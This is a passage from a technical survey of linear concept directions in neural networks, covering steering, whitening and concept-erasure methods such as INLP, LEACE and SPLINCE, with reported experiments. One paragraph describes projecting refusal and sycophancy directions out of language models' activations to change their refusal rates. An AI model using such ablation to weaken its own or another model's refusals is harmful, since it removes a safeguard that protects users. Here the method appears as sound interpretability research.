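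This approach is closely related to the symmetric method. If the directions must be exactly perpendicular and have length 1, the set with the smallest fitting error is the one Löwdin's formula gives when applied to the covariances between activations and labels. Like the symmetric method, this approach treats all attributes alike, but it also separates attributes whose true directions overlap, as those for smiling and an open mouth might.

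On CelebA, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, while their average AUROC for detecting the attributes fell only slightly. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". A small α even raised the average AUROC. With a very large α, the penalty outweighed the labels and AUROC dropped sharply, so the researchers recommend monitoring AUROC during training.

They then steered an image generator that encodes a photograph as a vector and decodes the vector back into an image. The ordinary "necktie" direction added a necktie, but also other features such as a mustache and eyeglasses. The adjusted direction added the necktie and changed the face less. This comparison is visual and covers only a few example images, so it doesn't measure how often side effects occur.

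Erogullari and colleagues tested removal in a more controlled experiment. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a classifier to recognize blond hair. They also put a white box in half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without one, so the box had a Δ of 0.4 with the timestamp.

The classifier learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair, so it did poorly when every test image had a timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp direction from its activations helped slightly on these images but clearly reduced accuracy on images without timestamps. With the adjusted direction, the classifier did well on both sets.

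Blond hair, like the box, could leak into the timestamp direction. If 15% of the photographs showed blond people, they would make up 93% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of the rest, a Δ of about 0.84. The ordinary direction would then include most of the shift for blond hair, and subtracting that direction would remove the information that the classifier needs. The adjustment could reduce both leaks because the researchers had labels for both attributes.

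### Contrasting several classes

Xenos and colleagues' contrastive covariance steering does not need labels for the unwanted attribute. It compares the target class with several other classes, such as examples of other concepts, and removes directions in which the other classes vary too. The method has four steps:

1. Average the class means to get a common center, and subtract it from every activation.
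2. Give each direction w a score: the target class's mean squared distance from the center along w, minus r times the same quantity averaged over the other classes.
3. Find the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score. A standard matrix calculation gives them without any training.
4. Take the vector from the center to the target class's mean, and keep only the part that lies within these k directions.

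In symbols, step 3 maximizes the trace of WᵀAW, where the columns of W are the k directions and

A = S_target − r·(average S of the other classes)

S is a class's covariance matrix computed around the common center instead of the class's own mean.

The choice of r affects how much of an unwanted topic remains in the corrected vector. Suppose the target concept has a shift of length 1 and a topic has a perpendicular shift of length 5. The topic occurs in 90% of the target examples and in half of the examples in each of many other classes. The uncorrected vector has a cosine of 0.89 with the topic direction. If the method keeps one direction, the correction lowers this cosine to 0.62 at r = 1 and to 0.03 at r = 10.

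If the topic never occurs in the other classes, no value of r will remove it, because those classes don't vary along the topic direction and so nothing distinguishes the topic from the concept.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on the topic-skewed data described earlier, which had lowered the uncorrected steering score from 0.565 to 0.306:

| Method, on topic-skewed data | Steering score | Cosine with topic direction |
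|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle, with topic labels | 0.583 | 0 |

Contrastive covariance steering recovered most of the oracle's gain from projecting out the known topic direction, but its score was still 12% lower with the skewed topics than with the natural mix. The test somewhat favors the method, because the other concepts covered a range of topics and the planted topic caused a large shift. A subtler attribute, or one that rarely occurs outside the target class, would be harder to remove.

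In the main experiments, the method outscored six other steering methods on all 12 combinations of three language models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, the source of the ten concepts in the topic test, human raters ranked five methods in the same order as the automatic judge. A plain instruction in the prompt still worked better than any steering method on that benchmark.

Part of the improvement came from measuring the target's mean against the center of all classes instead of a single neutral class. Removing shared directions added another 0.17 to 0.19 points on AxBench's two-point scale. These gains don't show how much of the removed variation was a leak, because the researchers planted a known attribute only in the topic test.

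Five to ten contrasting classes gave most of the benefit, and performance fell slightly when the number rose from 20 to 50. The best r ranged from 0 to 300 across concepts. Choosing r and k separately for each concept raised AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points over a common setting with r = 1, so the method needs both the extra classes and a way to measure steering quality.

The remedies therefore need different information:

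| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | A direction for b that contains little of a | Can reverse the leak, or remove part of u |
| Unmixing | Labels for a and b in the same data | Noisy when the minority cells are small |
| Orthogonality penalty | Labels for every attribute to be separated | Separates directions that truly overlap |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Several other classes in which the unwanted attribute varies | Keeps attributes found only in the target class |
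| Robust mean | Mostly clean data | Gives less weight to rare but valid examples |

### Whitening

Whitening needs only the labels for the target attribute. It rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction within each class, which reduces the influence of strongly varying attributes on the difference of means. The inverse covariance matrix in a discriminant probe has a similar effect. A simpler version removes only the direction in which activations vary most within the classes. In the additive model, that direction is close to v if b is strongly represented and the minority cells are not too small.

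A researcher's 2026 post on an online forum gives small-scale, mixed evidence for the simpler version. The researcher computed directions for refusing requests in three language models and for sycophancy in one of them, then tested whether projecting a direction out of the activations during generation reduced the behavior.

In Gemma 2, removing the plain difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the whitened direction lowered it by 17. In Llama 3, whitening made the refusal direction slightly less effective. It made no difference for sycophancy in that model, since the plain and whitened directions had a cosine of 1.00. In Mistral 7B, the cosine was only 0.12, and the researcher concluded that the plain direction was almost entirely a confound.

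The researcher proposes using the whitened direction whenever its cosine with the plain one is below 0.80, but chose this threshold using the same data. A low cosine shows that the plain direction lay largely along the main axis of variation within the classes. That axis could represent an unwanted attribute such as formality or length, but it could also represent how strongly an example shows the target behavior. Whitening would then remove part of the concept.

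## What is lost when a concept is removed

Concept erasure projects a direction out of every activation, not just out of one steering vector, so the whole dataset loses whatever the direction contains besides the intended concept. Suppose an employer wants to remove gender from the activations of biographies before a classifier sorts them by profession. The probe then predicts gender, and profession is the correlated attribute. If the gender direction partly encodes profession, removing it also damages the information about profession.

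### Iterative nullspace projection

A widely used removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender, and scale its weights to a vector w of length one.
2. Replace each activation x with x − (w·x)w, so that w·x becomes zero for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and repeat until no probe predicts gender better than always giving the more common answer.

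Iterative nullspace projection is named after the nullspace of a linear probe's weight vector w, which is the set of activations x for which w·x is zero. If the concept has more than two classes, each round of projection removes one direction per class. One round is usually not enough to remove a concept such as gender, because other directions still contain information about it.

*Null It Out* describes the projection as the least harmful way to remove w, because it changes the distances between activations as little as possible. But this guarantee doesn't cover the choice of w. If w points partly toward profession, the projection also removes some of the information about profession.

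### How removal makes a fair classifier unfair

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem in two dimensions. The first coordinate represents profession, with nurses positive and professors negative, and the second represents gender, with women positive and men negative. A profession classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, so gender does not affect its output.

Suppose the gender probe has the slanted weights w = (0.6, 0.8). By the lemma on maximum-margin probes, such a slant can occur even when the gender coordinate alone separates men from women perfectly. Two nurses have the same profession coordinate:

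| | Before | w·x | After projection | Classifier's new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (0.5, 2) | 1.9 | (−0.64, 0.48) | Professor |
| Male nurse | (0.5, −2) | −1.3 | (1.28, −0.96) | Nurse |

For the woman, the projection subtracts 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52), which makes her profession coordinate negative. For the man, it adds 1.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.78, 1.04). The unchanged classifier now gives the two nurses different answers because of their gender. Projecting out the true gender direction, (0, 1), would have moved both to (0.5, 0).

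If p and g are the original coordinates, the new profession coordinate is 0.64p − 0.48g. People far from the boundary keep their label. For example, a female nurse at (2, 2) moves to 0.32 on the profession axis, which is still positive.

After this round, all activations lie on a single line, and the only information left is the value of 0.8p − 0.6g. If that value still predicts gender, a second round will move every activation to (0, 0) and also remove the information about profession.

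Removing a concept can distort a classifier for a correlated concept even without a badly slanted probe. Suppose that half of the examples are women, half are nurses, and the correlation between the two is ρ. If we project out the difference of means for gender, women and men have the same average activation, and therefore the same average score on any linear profession classifier. But more of the women are nurses, which raises their average score relative to men's by ρ times the effect of being a nurse. The averages can be equal only if being a woman now lowers the score by the same amount. At ρ = 0.6, being a woman lowers the score by 60% as much as being a nurse raises it, even if the classifier originally ignored gender.

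### Mixing and eventual destruction

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues extends the two-dimensional example to any number of dimensions. It makes the same assumptions as their lemma, including that profession and gender start out in separate coordinates. Write p and g for the two sets of features, and wₚ and w_g for the probe's weights on them. After the first round, the profession features are

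p′ = p − (wₚ·p + w_g·g)wₚ

The theorem has three parts:

- **Mixing.** If the probe uses both sets of features, p′ depends on g, and the new gender features likewise depend on p. A projection has no inverse, so later rounds cannot undo the mixing.
- **Removing the wrong features.** If the probe uses only the profession features, the first round damages those and leaves gender untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely.
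- **Eventual destruction.** Each round shortens an activation, provided that the new probe's direction is not a combination of earlier ones and the original activation has a component along it. After enough rounds, nothing may be left.

A correlation between gender and profession makes the rounds of probing and projection continue. Even after a perfect removal of gender, profession would still predict gender better than chance, so the next probe would use profession and the next projection would remove it.

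### Tests on classifiers that did not use the concept

It is usually hard to tell whether a removal method took out the right features. Kumar and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so a correct removal should have left their answers unchanged. As with their clean probes, they trained these classifiers only on examples with one value of the concept. They used four datasets:

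| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For the first three datasets, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the task and then froze the model and the classifier. They ran INLP with probes trained on samples in which a share κ of the examples fit the correlation between task and concept. κ is 0.5 when the two are independent and 1 when every example fits the correlation. If each attribute is present in half of the examples, ρ = 2κ − 1, so a κ of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6.

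Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on MultiNLI for every κ above 0.5. It fell below 60% on the two Twitter datasets, where guessing gives 50%. On the synthetic data, it fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, but faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early, when task accuracy starts to drop, did not solve the problem. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy started to drop in the seventh round. By then, the classifier already showed the mixing that the theorem predicts. The original classifier had ignored sentence length, but changing the length now changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

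The tests on real text may have overstated the damage INLP does, because the fine-tuned models had kept almost no information about the concept. With κ = 0.5, a probe could not predict the concept better than chance, so at higher κ it had little to use except the task features. But INLP also failed on the synthetic data, where both the task and the concept were perfectly predictable from the activations, so the failure is not limited to weakly represented concepts.

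The difference on MultiNLI between κ = 0.5 and higher values suggests that training the removal probes on balanced data would partly help. But the collapse on the synthetic data at κ = 0.5 shows that even with balanced data, it isn't safe to run unlimited rounds of removal.

Kumar and colleagues propose their design as a sanity check for any removal method. If the method is given a classifier that does not use the concept, it should not produce one that does.

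### Amnesic probing

Researchers also remove concepts to find out whether a network uses them, which a probe alone cannot show. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing information about a property with INLP and measuring how much worse the network performs its task. If performance drops, they infer that the network was using the property.

One experiment removed grammatical and other properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words. Two controls checked whether a drop in accuracy was a side effect of the removal. The first removed the same number of random directions. The second appended the correct labels for the removed property to the activations and retrained the part of the network that predicts words. If this restores accuracy, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

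The table shows word-prediction accuracy when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | After removal | Random directions removed | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
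| Named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the first four properties matter for predicting words and that phrase boundaries do not, although a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations also destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy. Restoring the labels did not fully recover the lost accuracy.

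In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, classifiers that did not use the concept still lost accuracy after INLP. Amnesic probing treats such a drop as evidence that a model uses the concept, so it would have given the wrong result.

The two controls do not rule out this error. Suppose a profession classifier ignores gender, being a nurse shifts its score by 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the gender shift has length 5, and ρ is 0.6. In the additive model with perpendicular shifts, projecting out the difference of means for gender lowers accuracy from 98% to 83%. Removing one random direction out of several hundred would barely change accuracy, so the first control wrongly suggests that the classifier used gender. If we then supply the gender labels and retrain, the classifier can add back what the projection took from women's scores. Accuracy returns to about 98%, so the second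 control supports the same false conclusion.

The random control rules out damage from losing dimensions in general, but not damage to features that correlate with the concept. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the label control also has a weakness, because the removal may take out unrelated properties and retraining with the labels may make up for that damage. They also warn that their probes can rely on any feature that correlates with the label, and they advise caution about causal interpretations.

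It is more informative when performance doesn't drop, as with phrase boundaries. If removing a property along with its correlates does no harm, the model probably wasn't using any of them in linear form at that layer. But when the removal is in an earlier layer, later layers can partly rebuild what was lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual.

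The probe's direction may also miss what the network uses. In an online post, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested gender directions in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, by swapping the component along each direction between sentences such as "his favorite color is" and "her favorite color is" and checking whether the predicted next word changed accordingly. Directions from trained probes did poorly. In a later note, Fabien reported that removing the difference-of-means direction worked reasonably well on a broader set of texts, but that removing a gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

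### Removing fewer directions

INLP needs many rounds partly because it removes the direction of the probe's weights, which generally differs from the difference of means. After each projection, the two groups can still have different averages, which the next probe can use. Mean projection removes the difference of means, which makes the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two methods on gender in word embeddings. One mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbors of random words less.

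Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing on BERT for three of the properties. They compared INLP with mean projection and with LEACE, a closed-form erasure method. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing equally many random directions:

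| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT used either of the two. The other two methods removed only 12 to 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP, and removing those directions did more damage than removing random ones every time. Restoring the labels also brought accuracy to about 97% for both methods and all three properties.

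These results confirm that much of the damage under INLP came from removing too many directions. They do not resolve the objection about correlated features, because the false result for the profession classifier came from mean projection and passed the same two controls. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe their tests as evidence that removing the target information caused the drop, but the drop could also have come from removing other features that differ between parts of speech.

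*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe for each projection, which avoids reducing the number of dimensions that the activations span. But the method still depends on a probe, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any such method will fail in similar ways.

### Changing a concept instead of removing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that the most serious problems apply to removing a concept, not to interventions that change its value. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not the nearby "keys". With each method, they tried to remove or change the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) without affecting the other noun's.

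To judge the results, Canby and colleagues trained separate probes on data in which the two numbers were independent, so that these probes would not confuse them. They left the natural correlation in the data used by the interventions. Completeness measures how fully a method changed or removed the subject's number, and selectivity measures how little it affected the other noun's. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

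| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the concept. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries. FGSM changes the activation using the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

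The methods that change the concept were more reliable because they were more complete. The removal methods INLP and RLACE had the highest selectivity, the property at issue in Kumar and colleagues' criticism, so changing the
value did not avoid collateral damage in this experiment. The completeness scores may also put removal at a disadvantage. After a perfect removal, the probe that measures completeness should give singular and plural equal probability, but every subject in its training data was either singular or plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the low scores, though they regard it as a problem with the idea of removal itself.

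*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. Its main comparison includes AlterRep, FGSM and two other methods, but not INLP, so it doesn't show whether the INLP results hold for these newer models.

### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal trains a network not to encode the concept, instead of projecting it out afterward. One classifier learns the main task from the network's activations, while a second, the adversary, learns to predict the concept from the same activations. Training adjusts the network to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate.

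The adversary can fail even when the activations still contain the concept. Take the four people used earlier to illustrate the maximum-margin lemma, and suppose the network must compress the profession and gender features into one number. It could keep only profession, or add the two features and divide by √2:

| | Features | Profession only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
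| Male professor | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| Male nurse | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Female professor | (−3, 1) | −3 | −1.41 |

In both columns, the sign gives the correct profession for all four people, and an adversary that predicts gender from the sign is right for two of them. The adversary's accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the clean number from the mixture. But the smallest distance from zero is larger for the mixture, so a maximum-margin task classifier uses the mixture.

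This is the first part of Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues. The second part shows that the mixture can also score better on the combined training objective, because it helps the task classifier more than it helps the adversary. This second part requires further assumptions, including that the task and concept labels agree for the examples closest to the task boundary.

A correlation makes the adversary's accuracy even harder to interpret. If the network removed the concept perfectly, the task features would still predict it with accuracy κ. On MultiNLI, the adversary's accuracy stopped falling near κ, which is consistent with either complete or incomplete removal. Removal was incomplete, because the spuriousness score was still well above zero, though lower than after ordinary training. On the two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not reduce the score significantly.

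Kumar and colleagues tried adversary strengths from 0.00001 to 2, and none eliminated the classifier's reliance on the concept. Adversarial training also failed the sanity check, because classifiers that started with a spuriousness score near zero ended with a higher one on both MultiNLI and the synthetic data. On the synthetic data, adversarial training made the classifier use sentence length when 10% of the labels were flipped, but not when there was no label noise. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the reliance on length.

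### What a frozen representation leaves out

Both theorems assume that the network computing the activations is frozen. In Theorem 3.3, only one linear layer on top of it can adapt to the adversary. This is a large simplification, because adversarial methods normally train the whole network, which could learn different features. In the experiments on real text, the whole network was trainable, but the concept still remained.

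Researchers usually apply INLP to a finished model, so freezing the network is realistic, but they may retrain the final classifier afterward. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every round, the damage was smaller but still substantial. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on the three datasets they report when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped in the ninth round instead of the seventh, and changing the sentence length then shifted the predicted probability by about 10 percentage points instead of 25.

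Activations also did not shrink to zero on the real datasets, although the last part of the theorem might suggest they would. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to features unrelated to the concept, which remain because they don't help the probes predict it. A classifier retrained for a different task might therefore still work.

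## Removing a concept while keeping a correlated task label

Iterative nullspace projection damages correlated features partly because its probe directions are slanted and partly because it runs for many rounds. A method without these faults still has to remove some of the correlated attribute. If most nurses are women, preventing every linear classifier from predicting gender requires removing the whole difference between the mean representations of men and women, including the part that comes from profession. The goal requires this removal even when the means are estimated without error.

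### Linear guardedness requires equal means

Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear classifier predicts it better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. "Better" refers here to the average loss, for any convex loss function, such as the one that logistic regression minimizes. The two halves of the proof are short:

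- **Equal means are enough.** With a convex loss, replacing every activation with the mean of its class never raises a linear classifier's average loss. If the means are equal, this makes all inputs identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.
- **Unequal means are not guarded.** Start logistic regression from the best constant guess, with zero weights. The first step of gradient descent moves the weights along the difference of means and lowers the loss.

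Let d_b be the mean activation of women minus that of men. A transformation x′ = Px + c guards gender only if Pd_b = 0. In the additive model, where u is the "nurse" shift and v the "female" shift,

d_b = v + βu, where β = P(nurse | woman) − P(nurse | man)

β is the gap called Δ_b in the unmixing formula. It is about 0.55 for the 1,000 biographies used there, so P has to remove v + 0.55u. A better estimate of the true direction v would not help. If P removed only v, the average woman and the average man would still differ by 0.55Pu, and a linear classifier could use that difference to predict gender.

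### LEACE

Many transformations satisfy Pd_b = 0. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the difference of means, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, these steps reduce to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d_b)]·d_b, with w = Σₓ⁻¹d_b

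where μ is the mean of all activations and Σₓ is their covariance matrix. These weights w are those of a least-squares probe for gender. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE reads gender with the filter and subtracts the pattern.

Mean projection uses the same formula with w = d_b, so it also guards the concept but usually changes the activations more. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two methods are the same when the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between directions.

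Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. Accuracy in predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared the shares of men and women in each profession whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap between these shares, combined over all 28 professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

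Guardedness does not prevent this rebound, because it equalizes the average scores of all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

### Why guardedness conflicts with the task

Ideally, a profession score would distinguish nurses from professors and have the same average for men and women within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that no linear score of guarded activations can do both if gender and profession are correlated.

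Suppose that nurses have an average score of m₁ and professors an average of m₀, whatever their gender. Then:

average for women − average for men = [P(nurse | woman) − P(nurse | man)]·(m₁ − m₀) = β(m₁ − m₀)

guardedness makes this difference 0, so if β ≠ 0, then m₁ = m₀

The score therefore carries no linear information about profession. The proof holds however the activations were transformed, so it applies to any erasure method.

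A guarded score can still distinguish the professions if being a woman lowers it, as it does after mean projection. Every guarding transformation creates this offset, because in the additive model Pd_b = 0 means that

Pv = −βPu

For the 1,000 biographies, if being a nurse raises the score by 1, the average scores are:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 0 | −0.55 |
| Nurse | 1 | 0.45 |

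Women and men now have the same overall average score, about 0.14, but a female nurse's score is less than halfway from a male professor's to a male nurse's.

He and colleagues also estimate what this costs. Suppose a score is bell-shaped with the same spread in all four cells, and ranks a nurse above a professor of the same gender with probability Φ(k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If guarding leaves these same-gender comparisons unchanged, it changes the mixed ones to:

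female nurse above male professor: Φ((1 − β)k)

male nurse above female professor: Φ((1 + β)k)

If both probabilities were 90% before, they become 72% and 98% at β = 0.55. Pairs of a female nurse and a male professor are 13.5 times as common in these data as pairs of a male nurse and a female professor, so the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.80.

### Two possible goals

When β is not zero, a researcher who wants to keep the linear task signal can hide gender either overall or within each profession, but not both. Hiding it overall means that men and women have the same average score. Hiding it within each profession means that the activations carry no information about gender beyond what the profession already provides. These goals correspond, respectively, to demographic parity and equalized odds in research on fair classification.

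The right goal depends on whether people who see the activations are allowed to draw conclusions from the task label. An employer who wants a screening score to favor neither men nor women on average needs the overall version and has to accept the offset within professions. A hospital that shares activations so that others can diagnose a disease has agreed to reveal the diagnosis, so it cannot expect to hide everything that correlates with the diagnosis, but it can try to hide the rest.

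### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, chose the overall goal and tried to reduce the damage to the task. Their method, SPLINCE, requires the transformation to preserve the covariance between the activations and the task label. With two-valued labels, its two constraints are

Pd_b = 0 and Pdₐ = dₐ

where dₐ is the difference of means for profession. Both can hold only if dₐ and d_b are not parallel. Among the transformations that satisfy them, SPLINCE is the one that distorts the activations least.

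SPLINCE is an oblique projection, which means that it does not move activations perpendicularly onto the surface where they land. Like LEACE and mean projection, it moves them along d_b. The three methods differ only in the weights w that decide how far each activation moves:

| Method | w | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | d_b | Moves perpendicularly to the surface |
| LEACE | Σₓ⁻¹d_b | Smallest average change |
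| SPLINCE | Σₓ⁻¹(d_b − t·dₐ), with t chosen so that w·dₐ = 0 | Smallest average change that preserves dₐ |

Holstege and colleagues also proved that this choice often makes no difference. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after any of the three projections. Each projection discards only the position along d_b, so a reversible linear map converts one projection's output into another's, and the classifier can compensate for that map by changing its weights. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum.

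SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier has a penalty or stays frozen. In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognize professors' biographies, removed gender from the last layer and retrained the classifier with a penalty. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in the training data and removed it from the test data. When 90% of the training examples fit the correlation, LEACE reduced the squared length of the covariance with the task label to 7% of its original value. SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection for a two-valued concept, reduced it to 0.1%, while SPLINCE left it unchanged. The classifier was also more accurate with SPLINCE than with either other method, both overall and in the worst cell, and this advantage grew with the correlation. With a very weak penalty the advantage disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

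On all 28 professions, SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL each reached about 81.5% accuracy after retraining, with no statistically significant differences between them. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender is less strongly related to profession in the full set. When they did not retrain the classifier, SPLINCE and LEACE both reached about 81.1% and SAL reached 78.4%.

### SPLINCE in frozen language models

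Language models are the more natural use for SPLINCE, because retraining them after each removal is expensive. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They removed the stereotype score from the last layer and tried to keep the factual one. The table shows how many times higher the odds of "he" over "she" become in Llama 2 7B when each score rises by one unit, on test prompts where the two scores are uncorrelated:

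| | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLINCE increased the effect of factual gender by half rather than just preserving it. When the researchers applied SPLINCE to the last nine layers, the factor rose to 78.17.

The additive model suggests why. Since Pv = −βPu, the task's difference of means becomes

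Pdₐ = P(u + Δv) = (1 − Δβ)Pu = (1 − ρ²)Pu

where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. To keep this equal to dₐ, SPLINCE has to stretch the task attribute's own shift to dₐ/(1 − ρ²), which at ρ = 0.8 is 2.8 times dₐ. The opposing shift of the removed concept grows in proportion. The factors below 1 for the stereotype score are consistent with such an opposing shift, because they mean that a male stereotype now makes "he" slightly less likely.

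SPLINCE produced a similar exaggeration in photographs. When Holstege and colleagues used it to remove smiling from CelebA images while preserving the covariance with glasses, it darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them.

They also tested Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery", the model has to identify who "he" is. They removed information about whether a sentence fits a gender stereotype and preserved the covariance with the 40 professions. In two of three Llama models, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than SAL and LEACE did, mainly on sentences that contradict the stereotype. But Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell as they applied SPLINCE to more layers, perhaps because preserving the covariance with 40 professions imposes so many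 constraints.

The choice of projection also matters when testing whether a model uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions had no effect. If they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

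### Joint subspace estimation

An earlier method gives up full guardedness to protect the task. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) trains a probe for the concept and a probe for the task at the same time and requires their weights to be perpendicular. Repeating this step gives several directions for each. The method removes a direction only if it predicts the concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task. A profession direction that also predicts gender therefore stays, and a linear classifier can still use it to guess gender.

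The researchers tried a version of Kumar and colleagues' sanity check on BERT. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions using only sentence pairs without "!!" at the end. Removing the "!!" concept with joint subspace estimation did not change the classifier's accuracy, but removing it with LEACE or iterative nullspace projection reduced accuracy, especially when "!!" was strongly correlated with contradiction.

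With classifiers trained on correlated data, joint subspace estimation did better than these methods on two image datasets, but it did only about as well as LEACE on the sentence pairs. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the two concepts overlap in BERT's activations, which would violate the method's assumption that the concepts' directions are perpendicular.

### Task-conditional LEACE

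He and colleagues pursue the within-task goal directly. They begin by splitting the covariance between activations and gender into two parts:

Cov(x, b) = [q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀] + q(1 − q)Δ·dₐ

Here q is the share of nurses, c₁ is the covariance with gender among nurses, and c₀ is the same covariance among professors. The bracketed part is the information about gender within professions. The last term exists only because gender and profession are correlated.

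LEACE makes the whole sum zero. If LEACE leaves some of dₐ in place, the last term is not zero, so the bracketed part has to cancel it. Gender information must then remain within at least one profession. SPLINCE preserves dₐ completely, so this always happens when the labels are correlated.

Task-conditional LEACE instead makes c₁ and c₀ zero and leaves the last term alone. Its formula has the same structure as LEACE's:

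x′ = x − Σₓ^(1/2) P_C Σₓ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

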